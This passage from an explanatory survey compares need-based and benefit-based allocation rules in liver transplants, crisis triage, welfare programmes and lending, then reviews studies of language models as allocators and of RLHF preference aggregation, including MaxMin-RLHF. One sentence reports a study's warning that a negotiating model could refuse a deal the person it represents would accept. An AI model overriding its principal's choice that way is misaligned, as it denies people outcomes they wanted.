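The first three rows use different measures of who is worst off, and each identifies a different patient. The oldest patient is worst off by risk of death. The patient with itching is worst off by quality of life, but their benefit score is zero however bad the itching becomes, because the score counts only survival. The youngest patient is worst off by years lived, whether counted up to now or up to their expected death.

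The patient groups' submission includes accounts from people whom a survival score serves badly. One patient waited more than three years for a liver, became too ill to work and described "existing" instead of living. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had planned to end their own life if things got any worse. A third, on the variant list, waited two years with constant itching, unable to sleep or hold down a job. Campaigners chose these few accounts, so the accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, but they show a kind of harm that figures for deaths and life-years leave out.

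Even a simple urgency score may measure some people's need more accurately than others'. US officials recently revised the liver urgency score, MELD, partly to make access to transplants more equal for men and women. In the first six months, transplants for patients with a MELD score rose from 4,214 to 4,384, according to HRSA's *Six-Month Monitoring Report for Updated Liver Urgency Policy Shows Continued Success*.

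### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme to decide whether to keep it, as British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) told patients that March. The review committee presented draft recommendations in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft from a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often strikes in early adulthood, sets out the main ones:

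- a needs-based score that includes quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process, to start immediately
- a simpler and more flexible design, with a tool for calculating a patient's priority
- a single system for common conditions, variant syndromes and cancers, with extra points for patients with certain diagnoses.

The first of these would change the objective from benefit back to need. The UK would stop ranking patients by how much a transplant would help them, and would define need more broadly than the risk of dying. The 2013 simulation suggests that returning to need would not have to mean losing many years of life, but the need rule it tested was based only on survival. Giving weight to quality of life would move some livers to patients who could have survived longer without a transplant, and the simulation does not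 show how many deaths that would cause.

Quality of life is also difficult to measure. PSC Support reports that the committee found no well-tested tool for this setting. If the service used patients' own answers to help decide who received a liver, patients would have a reason to exaggerate, so the service would need measures that are hard to manipulate.

By December 2025 the committee had finished its work, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), the organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and introduce the changes. The policy in force still used the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support had reason to worry about delay because, according to the draft, some adjustments to the old scheme agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

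### Triage in a crisis

The shortage of livers is permanent, but a pandemic or a flood can create a shortage of ventilators or hospital beds within days. Many health systems have separate rules for such emergencies, called *crisis standards of care*. In normal times doctors usually treat the sickest first, but under crisis standards they treat those most likely to survive.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, give several examples of medical rationing that favours patients more likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic aimed to save the most lives, and gave priority to "patients for whom ventilator therapy would most likely be lifesaving". In 2020, Italian doctors similarly gave priority for intensive-care beds to patients with a much better chance of survival and more years ahead of them. Some guidelines also allow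 doctors to move a ventilator from a patient who will probably die to one who will probably live.

When Hurricane Katrina isolated Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans and cut its power in 2005, staff had to improvise. They sorted patients into those who could walk, those who needed help and those who were critically ill, and evacuated them in that order. They reasoned that the critically ill, many of whom had do-not-resuscitate orders, had the least to lose.

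Treating the patients most likely to survive does not always save the most lives. In the liver simulation, the rule that favoured patients with the longest survival after a transplant did almost as badly as the old scheme. Favouring likely survivors can work better for ventilators, because many patients who need one would die without it. If survival without treatment is close to zero for everyone, a patient's chance of survival with treatment is about the same as the gain from treatment. New York's wording refers to the treatment saving the patient's life, so it is closer to gain than a rule based on survival alone.

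### A rule that changes with total welfare

Echenique and colleagues ask whether one consistent rule could favour the sickest in good times and efficiency in bad ones. Their first example shows why this is difficult. Two patients need the only ventilator. One is frail and has a 10% chance of survival, and the other is robust and has a 50% chance. The ventilator would double either patient's chance.

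| Who gets the ventilator | Frail patient | Robust patient | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patient | 20% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Robust patient | 10% | 100% | 55% | 10% |

The hospital treats the robust patient if it maximises average welfare and the frail one if it maximises the minimum. Suppose it measures welfare by the average in a crisis and by the minimum in normal times, and defines a crisis as welfare below 40%. Either assumption about which situation it is in then leads to a decision that contradicts it. If the hospital assumes a crisis, it treats the robust patient and welfare is 55%, so there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the frail patient and welfare is 20%, so there is a crisis.

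The proposed solution is to make the weight on the worst-off patient rise smoothly with welfare, and to require that the welfare level used to set the weight is also the level that results. In the version that Echenique and colleagues work through, the score is the mixture of mean and minimum described earlier, with welfare itself, v, as the weight on the minimum:

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

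Welfare appears on both sides, but the equation has a single solution:

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

Treating the robust patient gives 0.55/1.45, or 0.38, and treating the frail patient gives 0.35/1.15, or 0.30. The hospital should therefore treat the robust patient, and there is no longer a contradiction.

This rule can reverse the ranking of two options when everyone's prospects shrink by the same proportion. If one option gives two people survival chances of 20% and 80%, and another gives each of them 40%, the scores are 0.38 and 0.40, so the equal option ranks higher. If all the chances are halved, the scores become 0.22 and 0.20, and the unequal option ranks higher. Alpha fairness would give the same ranking in both cases.

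The reversal can go only one way. If the rule prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still do so when both shrink in proportion. Echenique and colleagues call this property *increasing inequality aversion*. They prove that this axiom and four more technical ones lead to a family of rules, each of which scores an outcome by the least favourable weights in a permitted set that grows as welfare rises. In the earlier game, where an adversary decides who the designer will be, the adversary therefore has more freedom when welfare is higher.

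### When the hospital should switch

The same formula can guide the allocation of many ventilators. Suppose there are 100 patients, some frail and some robust, with the same chances of survival as before. Echenique and colleagues prove that the hospital can get the highest possible score either by treating the robust first and then the frail or by doing the reverse, so it needs to compare only these two policies.

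With 60 ventilators and 15 frail patients, treating the frail first scores 0.459 and treating the robust first scores 0.451, so the frail should come first. With 30 frail patients, the scores are 0.412 and 0.430, so the robust should come first. The number of frail patients at which the better policy changes depends on the supply of ventilators.

| Ventilators per 100 patients | Frail patients come first if there are fewer than |
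|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 20 |
| 80 | 32.5 |
| 90 | 79 |

A crisis can therefore trigger the switch by reducing the supply of ventilators or by making more patients frail. The limit rises steeply near the bottom of the table because, once there are more ventilators than robust patients, some frail patients get one under either policy. The hospital then gives up less by treating all the frail patients first.

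If there are more frail patients than ventilators, the robust always come first, because the lowest individual chance of survival stays at 10% whatever the hospital does. A fixed mixture gives the same result. But the worst-group objective would still favour the frail as a group. With 30 ventilators and 60 frail patients, treating the frail would raise their average survival from 10% to 15%.

Allowing the weight to change with welfare makes less difference than the triage examples might suggest. With a fixed weight of 4/9 on the minimum, the hospital would put the frail first if there were fewer than 20 of them, whether it had 40 ventilators or 60. Under the self-referential rule, this limit falls from 20 to 17.5 as the supply falls from 60 to 40. In a severe crisis, the hospital switches mainly because it can no longer treat all of the worst-off patients.

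The conflict also depends on the assumption that a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same number, so robust patients gain more. If it raised the frail patient's chance from 10% to 60% and the robust patient's from 50% to 80%, both the average and the minimum would favour giving it to the frail patient.

A hospital could avoid the original contradiction more simply by declaring a crisis when ventilators run short, because a shortage does not depend on who receives them. Echenique and colleagues reply that someone would then have to justify both the trigger and the rules that apply before and after it. That is true, but staff can count ventilators during an emergency, when few could calculate social welfare.

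### Crises that raise the priority of the worst-off

Some people think a society should care more about its worst-off members in times of hardship. Echenique and colleagues illustrate this with incomes. One might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000, because the person earning $25,000 would be close to poverty. If all the incomes doubled, one might accept the unequal pair, $190,000 and $50,000, over $100,000 each because its total is higher.

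They show that a second family of rules fits this view. In these rules, the set of permitted weights shrinks as welfare rises, so the rule moves from the minimum towards the average. In the simplest case, a planner considers only the worst-off person until everyone has reached some threshold, and then considers only the total. Vaccination could work similarly, prioritizing the most vulnerable while immunity is low and switching to the most efficient schedule later.

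Governments have sometimes protected poor pupils in this way. When Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13% in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the government gave scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts. School enrolment did not fall significantly. In 2021, the US Congress gave schools emergency money on the condition that states did not cut spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere.

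These policies do not prove that the governments had become more averse to inequality. A scholarship may keep a poor child in school during a recession, while a richer child would have stayed anyway. The poorest students would then gain the most, so a government that cared only about average welfare would also put them first. Not all governments respond to hard times this way. During the 2008 recession, US school budget cuts gave the worst-off students lower priority.

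## Repeated decisions: when helping the neediest first raises the long-run average

A housing office or a cash programme chooses whom to help every month, unlike a surgeon, who transplants a given liver only once. People turned away one month may be worse off by the next, so helping the neediest first could lead to higher average welfare in the long run, even if it raises the average less in the first month.

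Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) work out when helping the neediest first raises the long-run average in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*. Their model builds on a 1975 model by the economists Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild of how a manager should divide attention among projects. Radner and Rothschild called one approach "putting out fires" and another "staying with a winner".

### A model in which neglect is costly

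In each round, a planner can help M of N people. A person with welfare u gains f(u) on average if helped and loses g(u) on average if not. The losses represent events such as illness or unemployment, and random shocks make each round's changes vary around these averages. Helping someone also spares them the loss, so the effect of help is f(u) + g(u).

A *needs-first* policy helps the M people with the lowest welfare. A *gain-seeking* policy helps the M people for whom f(u) + g(u) is largest in the current round. Wu and colleagues also test a policy that helps the people with the highest welfare, and versions for a planner who knows only f or only g.

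The main result relies on four assumptions, apart from some technical ones about the shocks:

- Gains never fall as welfare rises. They range from f_min for the poorest to f_max for the richest.
- Losses never rise as welfare rises. They range from g_max for the poorest to g_min for the richest.
- These four limits are the same for everyone, although the path between them can differ from person to person.
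- The *survival condition* holds, which with common limits means that M × f_min > (N − M) × g_max.

Under the survival condition, there is enough help to outweigh the losses even if everyone is poor. The first two assumptions describe a society in which advantages accumulate. The Kenyan cash trial loosely fits the first assumption, because the households that gained most in consumption were not the poorest.

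### Three people over five rounds

Suppose there are no random shocks and a planner can help one of three people in each round. Help adds 9 to a person's welfare if they are below 20 and 14 otherwise. A person without help loses 4 if below 20 and 1 otherwise. The survival condition holds because 9 is more than 2 × 4. Compared with no help, help makes a difference of 13 for someone below 20 and 15 for anyone else, so the gain-seeking policy starts with A, the only person above 20.

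| Round | A, B, C under needs-first | Mean | A, B, C under gain-seeking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 18, 12 | 20.0 | 30, 18, 12 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 29, 14, 21 | 21.3 | 44, 14, 8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 28, 23, 20 | 23.7 | 58, 10, 4 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 27, 22, 34 | 27.7 | 72, 6, 0 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 26, 36, 33 | 31.7 | 86, 2, −4 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 40, 35, 32 | 35.7 | 100, −2, −8 | 30.0 |

The gain-seeking policy has the higher mean for the first two rounds. By then the needs-first policy has brought everyone up to at least 20, where people gain more when helped and lose less when not. From round 3, the needs-first mean rises by 4 a round. The gain-seeking mean rises by only 2 because B and C each still lose 4 a round under that policy.

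### Why the gain-seeking policy falls behind

Wu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Under their assumptions, average welfare eventually grows per round by

needs-first: (M × f_max − (N − M) × g_min) / N

gain-seeking: (M × f_max − (N − M) × g_max) / N

Under the needs-first policy, everyone's welfare grows without limit, so in the long run the people it helps gain the maximum, f_max, and the others lose as little as possible. The gain-seeking policy eventually helps only the same M people. Random shocks may let someone else overtake one of them, and the policy then switches to that person. But each new group of M has at least some fixed chance of staying ahead for good, so the switching eventually stops. The people in the final group also gain f_max, but everyone else loses the maximum, g_max, in every round.

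The difference between the two growth rates is (N − M)/N × (g_max − g_min), which depends only on how much faster poor people lose welfare than rich people do. If everyone loses at the same rate, the growth rates are equal, but the early lead can last. In the example, if people lose 2 in each round they are neglected, the gain-seeking policy is 5 points ahead on the mean after three rounds and stays there, because both means then rise equally fast. In simulations where richer people lose more than poorer ones, Wu and colleagues find that the utilitarian policies do better.

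The conflict also depends on help having its largest effect on people who are already well off. If losses fall faster than gains rise as welfare increases, f(u) + g(u) is largest for the poorest, so the gain-seeking policy also helps them first. British liver patients may be closer to this case, since ranking them by need or by benefit saved almost the same number of years of life.

A third policy, choosing M people at random in each round, has the same long-run growth rate as needs-first. So the theorem is more an argument against neglecting the same people forever than for finding the neediest. In the simulations, random selection took longer to approach that rate, but the delay disappeared when the planner could help more people per round.

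### When help is too scarce

The result reverses under the *ruin condition*, which is M × f_max < (N − M) × g_min when everyone has the same limits. Help is then too scarce to offset the losses, even if everyone is rich. The needs-first policy spreads help across people whose welfare all keeps falling, while the gain-seeking policy sustains the welfare of M people.

Suppose help raises a person's welfare by 3 if it is below 20 and by 6 if it is above, while neglect lowers it by 6 below 20 and by 4 above. Under the needs-first policy, everyone eventually falls below 20, and the mean then drops by (6 + 6 − 3)/3 = 3 a round. Under the gain-seeking policy, A rises by 6 a round while B and C each fall by 6, so the mean drops by only 2. The two objectives disagree again, because the gain-seeking policy gives higher average welfare but makes the worst-off person's welfare fall twice as fast.

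Many real programmes probably lie between the survival and ruin conditions, where Wu and colleagues leave the comparison open. The better policy can then depend on where people start. If help in the first example added only 6 to a person below 20, the survival condition would fail but the ruin condition would not be met. If all three people start at 30, needs-first keeps them above 20 and gives the higher long-run average. If they all start at 10, one person's gain of 6 is smaller than the other two's combined loss of 8, so everyone declines under needs-first, while concentrating on one person eventually lifts that person past 20 and raises the mean. An agency in the second position might do best to mix the policies or ask for a larger budget.

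### The simulation with US incomes

To illustrate the theorem, Wu and colleagues took starting welfare levels from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US Census Bureau survey. They condensed 39,720 people into 206 simulated individuals and ran the model for 6,000 steps, helping either 1 or 10 individuals at each step. The utilitarian policies produced higher average welfare at first, but the needs-first policies overtook them after a few hundred steps and stayed ahead.

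The survey supplied only the starting incomes. Wu and colleagues generated the gains and losses themselves, within limits that suit the theorem, so the simulation cannot show that American incomes behave this way. The survival condition is also hard to meet with so few interventions. Helping 1 person in 206 satisfies it only if the smallest gain from help is more than 205 times the largest loss from neglect. With 10 interventions, the gain must still be almost 20 times the loss. Also, if a step is a month, a few hundred steps take decades, so a government that cares about the next five years might reasonably choose the other policy.

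Two variations weaken the result without overturning it. When the limits on gains and losses differed moderately between people, needs-first still tended to win by step 6,000. When help becomes less effective above some level of welfare, a gain-seeking planner may choose to help poorer people anyway, and Wu and colleagues prove only that needs-first does at least as well with positive probability.

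A more serious limitation is that welfare in the model can fall indefinitely, whereas incomes and many other measures of welfare have a floor. If welfare in the three-person example could not drop below zero, B and C would stop losing once they reached it, and the gain-seeking policy's total would then rise by 14 a round, against 12 for needs-first. Its total would again be the higher one from round 9, with B and C left at zero. The long-run average favours needs-first only if the people left behind keep getting worse off, or if their hardship does harm that is still included in the measure of welfare.

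The theorem is also compatible with maximising average welfare. Both policies are judged by the average, and the one labelled utilitarian maximises it only one round ahead. A planner who wanted the highest average after three rounds of the first example would help C, then B, and then anyone, as needs-first does. Under the survival condition, no policy can achieve a higher long-run growth rate than needs-first, so a utilitarian planning for the long run could use it as a simple way to raise the average. Needs-first requires knowing only who is worst off, whereas the gain-seeking policy requires an estimate of everyone's gain.

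Wu and colleagues apply the lesson to Austria's plan to favour jobseekers with middling prospects. A short evaluation could make the plan look better than it is. To test this, researchers would need to measure how quickly jobseekers' prospects worsen without help, as well as how much the programmes improve them.

### Loans that change the borrowers

Much of the other work on repeated decisions concerns lending, because repaying a loan can improve a borrower's later prospects and defaulting can damage them. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that repeatedly equalising approval rates can widen the gap between groups. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) recounts that the optimal policy that ignores fairness at least avoids stagnation in Liu and colleagues' model.

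Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises an applicant's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Jabbari and Wang call applicants between these two thresholds investment candidates. A loan improves their prospects on average, although the lender expects to lose money on it now.

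Jabbari and Wang define fairness as a small gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions. Closing that gap in a single round can cost a lender almost all its profit, even when the groups start out nearly identical. They prove that, over many rounds, simple policies of lending to investment candidates can close the gap with little lost profit, because the borrowers become profitable. The cost is again measured in the lender's profit, not in average welfare.

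Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a lender would have done better with a fairer policy. They compare policies that looked like reasonable compromises on past data, then re-evaluate each on the population it produces. One version of fairness minimises the burden on the worst-off group, such as its rejection rate, and never lowers any group's approval rate. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them cheaper to serve afterwards than rejecting them would, then putting too little weight on this kind of fairness is worse for the lender and no better for the worst-off group.

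In the example, the lender expects no profit from an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. But if the applicant repays and that chance rises to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.25. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next loan. Rejecting the applicant now gives up the chance of that later profit. When fairness instead means a small gap between groups, the policy may also reject more of the advantaged group, and the lender benefits only if its gains on one group exceed its losses on the other.

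A lender can gain when a borrower becomes worse off. Suppose the lender is judged by the accuracy of its decisions. Approving an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is right 60% of the time. If a default lowers that person's chance of repaying to 10%, rejecting them is right 90% of the time, so the lender's accuracy improves because the borrower is worse off.

### Fairness rules that lose their effect

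Some fairness rules work at first and later stop having an effect. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lending market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using US census data in which the men start out wealthier. Repaid loans add to wealth, and groups that are wealthier or have had more approvals apply more often. A learning algorithm sets the lending policy to pursue both profit and one of several fairness aims, taking these later effects into account.

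| Aim added to profit | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Men's growth in wealth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Highest total of the groups' mean wealth | 4.7 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| Highest wealth of the poorer group | 1.3 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Smallest wealth gap | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

*Averages over ten runs.*

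The second rule eventually produced nearly the same results as having no rule. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, so the requirement no longer affected its decisions. But men applied more often and received four times as many loans per person, and women gradually stopped applying. Only a penalty on the wealth gap itself influenced the lender throughout.

Under maximin, women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's, and judging by the other rows, women overtook men and finished far ahead. This is odd, because a lender maximising the wealth of the poorer group would have switched to favouring men once women overtook them. The result may therefore reflect how the algorithm learned more than the objective it was given. The table also reports profit and gaps but not the wealth of the poorer group, so we can't tell from it which aim served the worst-group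 objective best.

Lending more is unusually safe for borrowers in this market, because a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower no poorer. Palit and colleagues present the simulator as a test-bed rather than a guide to practice.

A planner can choose a policy for its long-run outcome instead of correcting the decisions in each round. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) search for a fixed policy that leads to a chosen long-run distribution, such as equal credit scores across groups, from any starting distribution. The planner must know how decisions change people, and those effects must stay the same over time.

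### Learning while allocating

An agency that helps only the neediest cannot estimate f and g from its own records, because it has no similar untreated people for comparison. A randomised trial would solve this but would give some help to people in less need.

*Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) proposes a compromise that allocates help partly at random but gives needier people better odds of receiving it. This can often keep 90% of the value of targeting the neediest, while needing less than twice as many participants as a randomised trial to estimate the average effect. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) adapts the idea to waiting lists. It assigns applicants to priority queues partly at random, with odds that depend on their assessed risk, and illustrates the designs with data from a US housing programme.

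Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, let the agency choose its welfare function first and learn people's benefits as it goes. Their algorithm gives everyone the resource once and then repeats these steps:

1. Make an optimistic estimate of each person's benefit, with a larger margin for people it has observed less.
2. Find the lottery odds that would maximise the chosen welfare function if those estimates were correct.
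3. Draw the recipients, observe how much they benefit, and update their estimates.

Suppose two people compete for one place each round, and a place is worth 10 to the first person and 5 to the second. To maximise the average, the algorithm should learn to give every place to the first person. Under maximin, it should give the first person a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, so that each expects a benefit of about 3.3 per round. Under proportional fairness, each person gets an even chance whatever the benefits are, so the algorithm doesn't need to learn them.

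Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best fixed lottery shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The guarantee covers the average, maximin and many rules in between. In simulations with 50 people, the shortfall was usually largest at an intermediate number of places. Mistakes have less effect when there are very few places, and few mistakes are possible when nearly everyone gets a place.

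The model sets each person's welfare at zero if they don't get a place, so its maximin rule favours the people who benefit least from the resource, who may not be the poorest. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow for different starting points. They also assume that a person's average benefit never changes. In the three-person example, C gains 9 from help in round 1 and 14 in round 3, so an algorithm that averaged those observations would underestimate how much C gains from help now.

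## Language models that allocate, and models trained on the preferences of different groups

In the systems described so far, a designer chose the objective and wrote it as a formula. A large language model asked to divide a resource has no such formula. Whether it favours the average or the worst-off may depend on its training, the wording of the request or how much it reasons before answering. Developers face the same choice when they train the model, because they use the preferences of people who disagree about what a good answer is.

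### Language models as allocators

In one early test, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide items among a few people. Their paper, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrates the possible aims of such a division with an example in which one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Welfare | Total | Aim it meets |
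|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | 120 | Highest total |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | 110 | Highest minimum |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | 70 | Equality |

In the experiment, dividing equally meant throwing an item away, which left both people worse off than under maximin. People often chose the most equal division anyway, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely did. The models maximised total welfare unless the prompt told them to be fair. When told to be fair, they mostly chose a division in which nobody preferred someone else's share, followed by the one that left the worst-off person as well off as possible. But GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the equal division when given a menu of options, so the format of the question changed which objective they seemed to follow.

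Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models on a longer task. The allocator hands out questions one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of differing ability. If a recipient answers wrongly, the allocator reassigns the question, up to a limit. The number of questions a recipient gets counts as its welfare, as if each were a day's work. The score is

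(1 − Gini coefficient) × (correct answers / cost)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of questions and close to 1 if one recipient gets them all. The cost depends on the length of the recipients' answers.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
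| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has received least goes first | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the highest returns go first | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random assignment, and none beat either of the last two rules. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, but the low scores reflect a lack of skill as well as a preference for efficiency. A good utilitarian allocator would have achieved a high return, yet the highest return of any model was 69.46, little more than half that of the simple rule in the last row. Grok-4 did worse on both equality and return than the rule that favours whoever has received least. The allocators could see public ratings of the recipients, and the models that rank highest for general conversation tended to trust these ratings over the results. All the allocators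 saw only the three most recent rounds of history, which may have made the task harder.

Small changes to the prompt altered the allocations. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. They also tested four kinds of social pressure on ten of the models. Promising a reward for equal shares, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to evidence or to shared values raised the equality score by only 0.02 or 0.03.

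The benchmark does not measure how well the worst-off recipient does. Suppose there are 66 questions. If eleven recipients get 6 each and the twelfth gets none, the equality score is 0.92. If six recipients get 4 each and the other six get 7 each, the score falls to 0.86, even though the worst-off recipient now gets 4 instead of none. The recipients are also models with no stake in the outcome, and a question counts towards a recipient's welfare even if the recipient answers it incorrectly.

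### Models and people on the same questions

Two studies from 2026 asked newer models and people the same questions. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Each person learned what the items were worth to them and what they would receive, then said whether their share was acceptable or they wanted to swap. The models answered the same questions in the same order.

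The models were less likely than people to accept a share. One standard in the study, the *maximin share*, applies maximin to a single person's own valuation. It is the highest value that person can give the worst bundle when dividing the treasure into four. When participants could see everyone's bundles, people accepted 86% of shares that met the maximin share, a full quarter of the total value, or a slightly relaxed version of that quarter. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, accepted 19%.

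Models also made over 80% of the available swaps that would help both sides, while people made fewer than half. Some people gave up value to help another pirate, which most models never did. The models were acting as recipients, so these results are more relevant to a model that negotiates for someone than to one that runs a programme. Han and colleagues warn that such a negotiating model could refuse a deal that the person it represents would have accepted. Their scenarios also leave out need, so they do not test whether a model would put the neediest first.

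The other study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), described two patients who needed the same kidney transplant, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. Twelve models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, close to people's average of 4.42. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. Extended reasoning brought most models' views on responsibility closer to people's, but if anything made them more likely to choose at random.

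If the two patients have the same need and would gain equally, the average-welfare objective and maximin both give them equal priority, so a lottery is consistent with either. The disagreement is about whether patients can deserve a lower priority. A hospital would have to specify whether such behaviour should count instead of relying on a model's default.

### How a single reward model favours the majority

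Developers shape a language model's defaults partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called annotators compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

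new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a detailed answer to a short one in 90% of comparisons, and the other 20% prefer it in only 10%. The detailed answer then wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of all comparisons, so a reward model trained on everyone's preferences scores it 1.05 higher than the short one. A model trained only on the majority's preferences would score it 2.2 higher, and one trained only on the minority's would score it 2.2 lower.

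If the original model gave each answer half the time, a model trained with a penalty of β = 1 gives the detailed answer 74% of the time. This is the same as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for preferences that depend linearly on known features of the answers. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the model gives the detailed answer 99.5% of the time, and the minority hardly ever gets the answer it wants.

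RLHF can also fail to maximise average welfare. Suppose the majority, 80% of people, prefers the detailed answer in 65% of comparisons and the minority prefers it in 2%. The detailed answer still wins overall, with 52.4%. But if differences in reward measure welfare, it adds 0.62 for each member of the majority and subtracts 3.89 for each member of the minority, an average loss of 0.28. The pooled percentage reflects how many comparisons an answer won, but not how much more strongly the minority feels.

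*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that no method can reliably find the answer with the highest average welfare from pooled percentages alone, because populations with different average welfare can produce the same percentages. With more than two answers, a flexible enough reward model ranks them by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

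### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that training with a single reward model must leave some groups with a worse model than one built for them alone. The minimum size of this gap grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks. Their alternative applies the worst-group objective to preferences:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
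2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate the language model's average reward according to each group's reward model.
5. Adjust the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 4.

The last two steps resemble group DRO, except that at each step all the weight goes to a single group.

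Step 2 requires several comparisons from each annotator. If half of a population strongly prefers one answer and half strongly prefers the other, each answer wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Asking each person for a second comparison can distinguish these cases, because someone with a strong preference will tend to answer the same way again. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models of preference, two comparisons per annotator are enough to optimise any welfare function, while one is not enough for an egalitarian objective.

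Step 4 also requires a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because the preference formula uses only differences between scores. But it raises the group's average reward by 5, so that average may no longer be the lowest. Developers cannot learn the welfare levels that maximin requires from comparisons between answers, so they have to decide where each group's zero lies. Wojtowicz and colleagues set it at the welfare a person would get if the model chose between the two answers at random.

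Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. They then trained language models and measured how often GPT-4 chose their answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

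| Training | First group (the majority where sizes differ) | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |

*Win rate against the original model, in per cent.*

In this test, MaxMin-RLHF did better for both the majority and the minority. But the test used only 50 prompts, and differences of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance. The reward models for MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal numbers of simulated users in each group, so the first row is the fairer comparison. That comparison doesn't show how well the method works when the minority is small.

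### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examined that case in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They repeated another of the original experiments, in which a majority wants positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones, and varied the minority's share. As the minority shrank, MaxMin-RLHF produced worse reviews for it. The minority had to be about 20% of the annotators before its results came close to the majority's.

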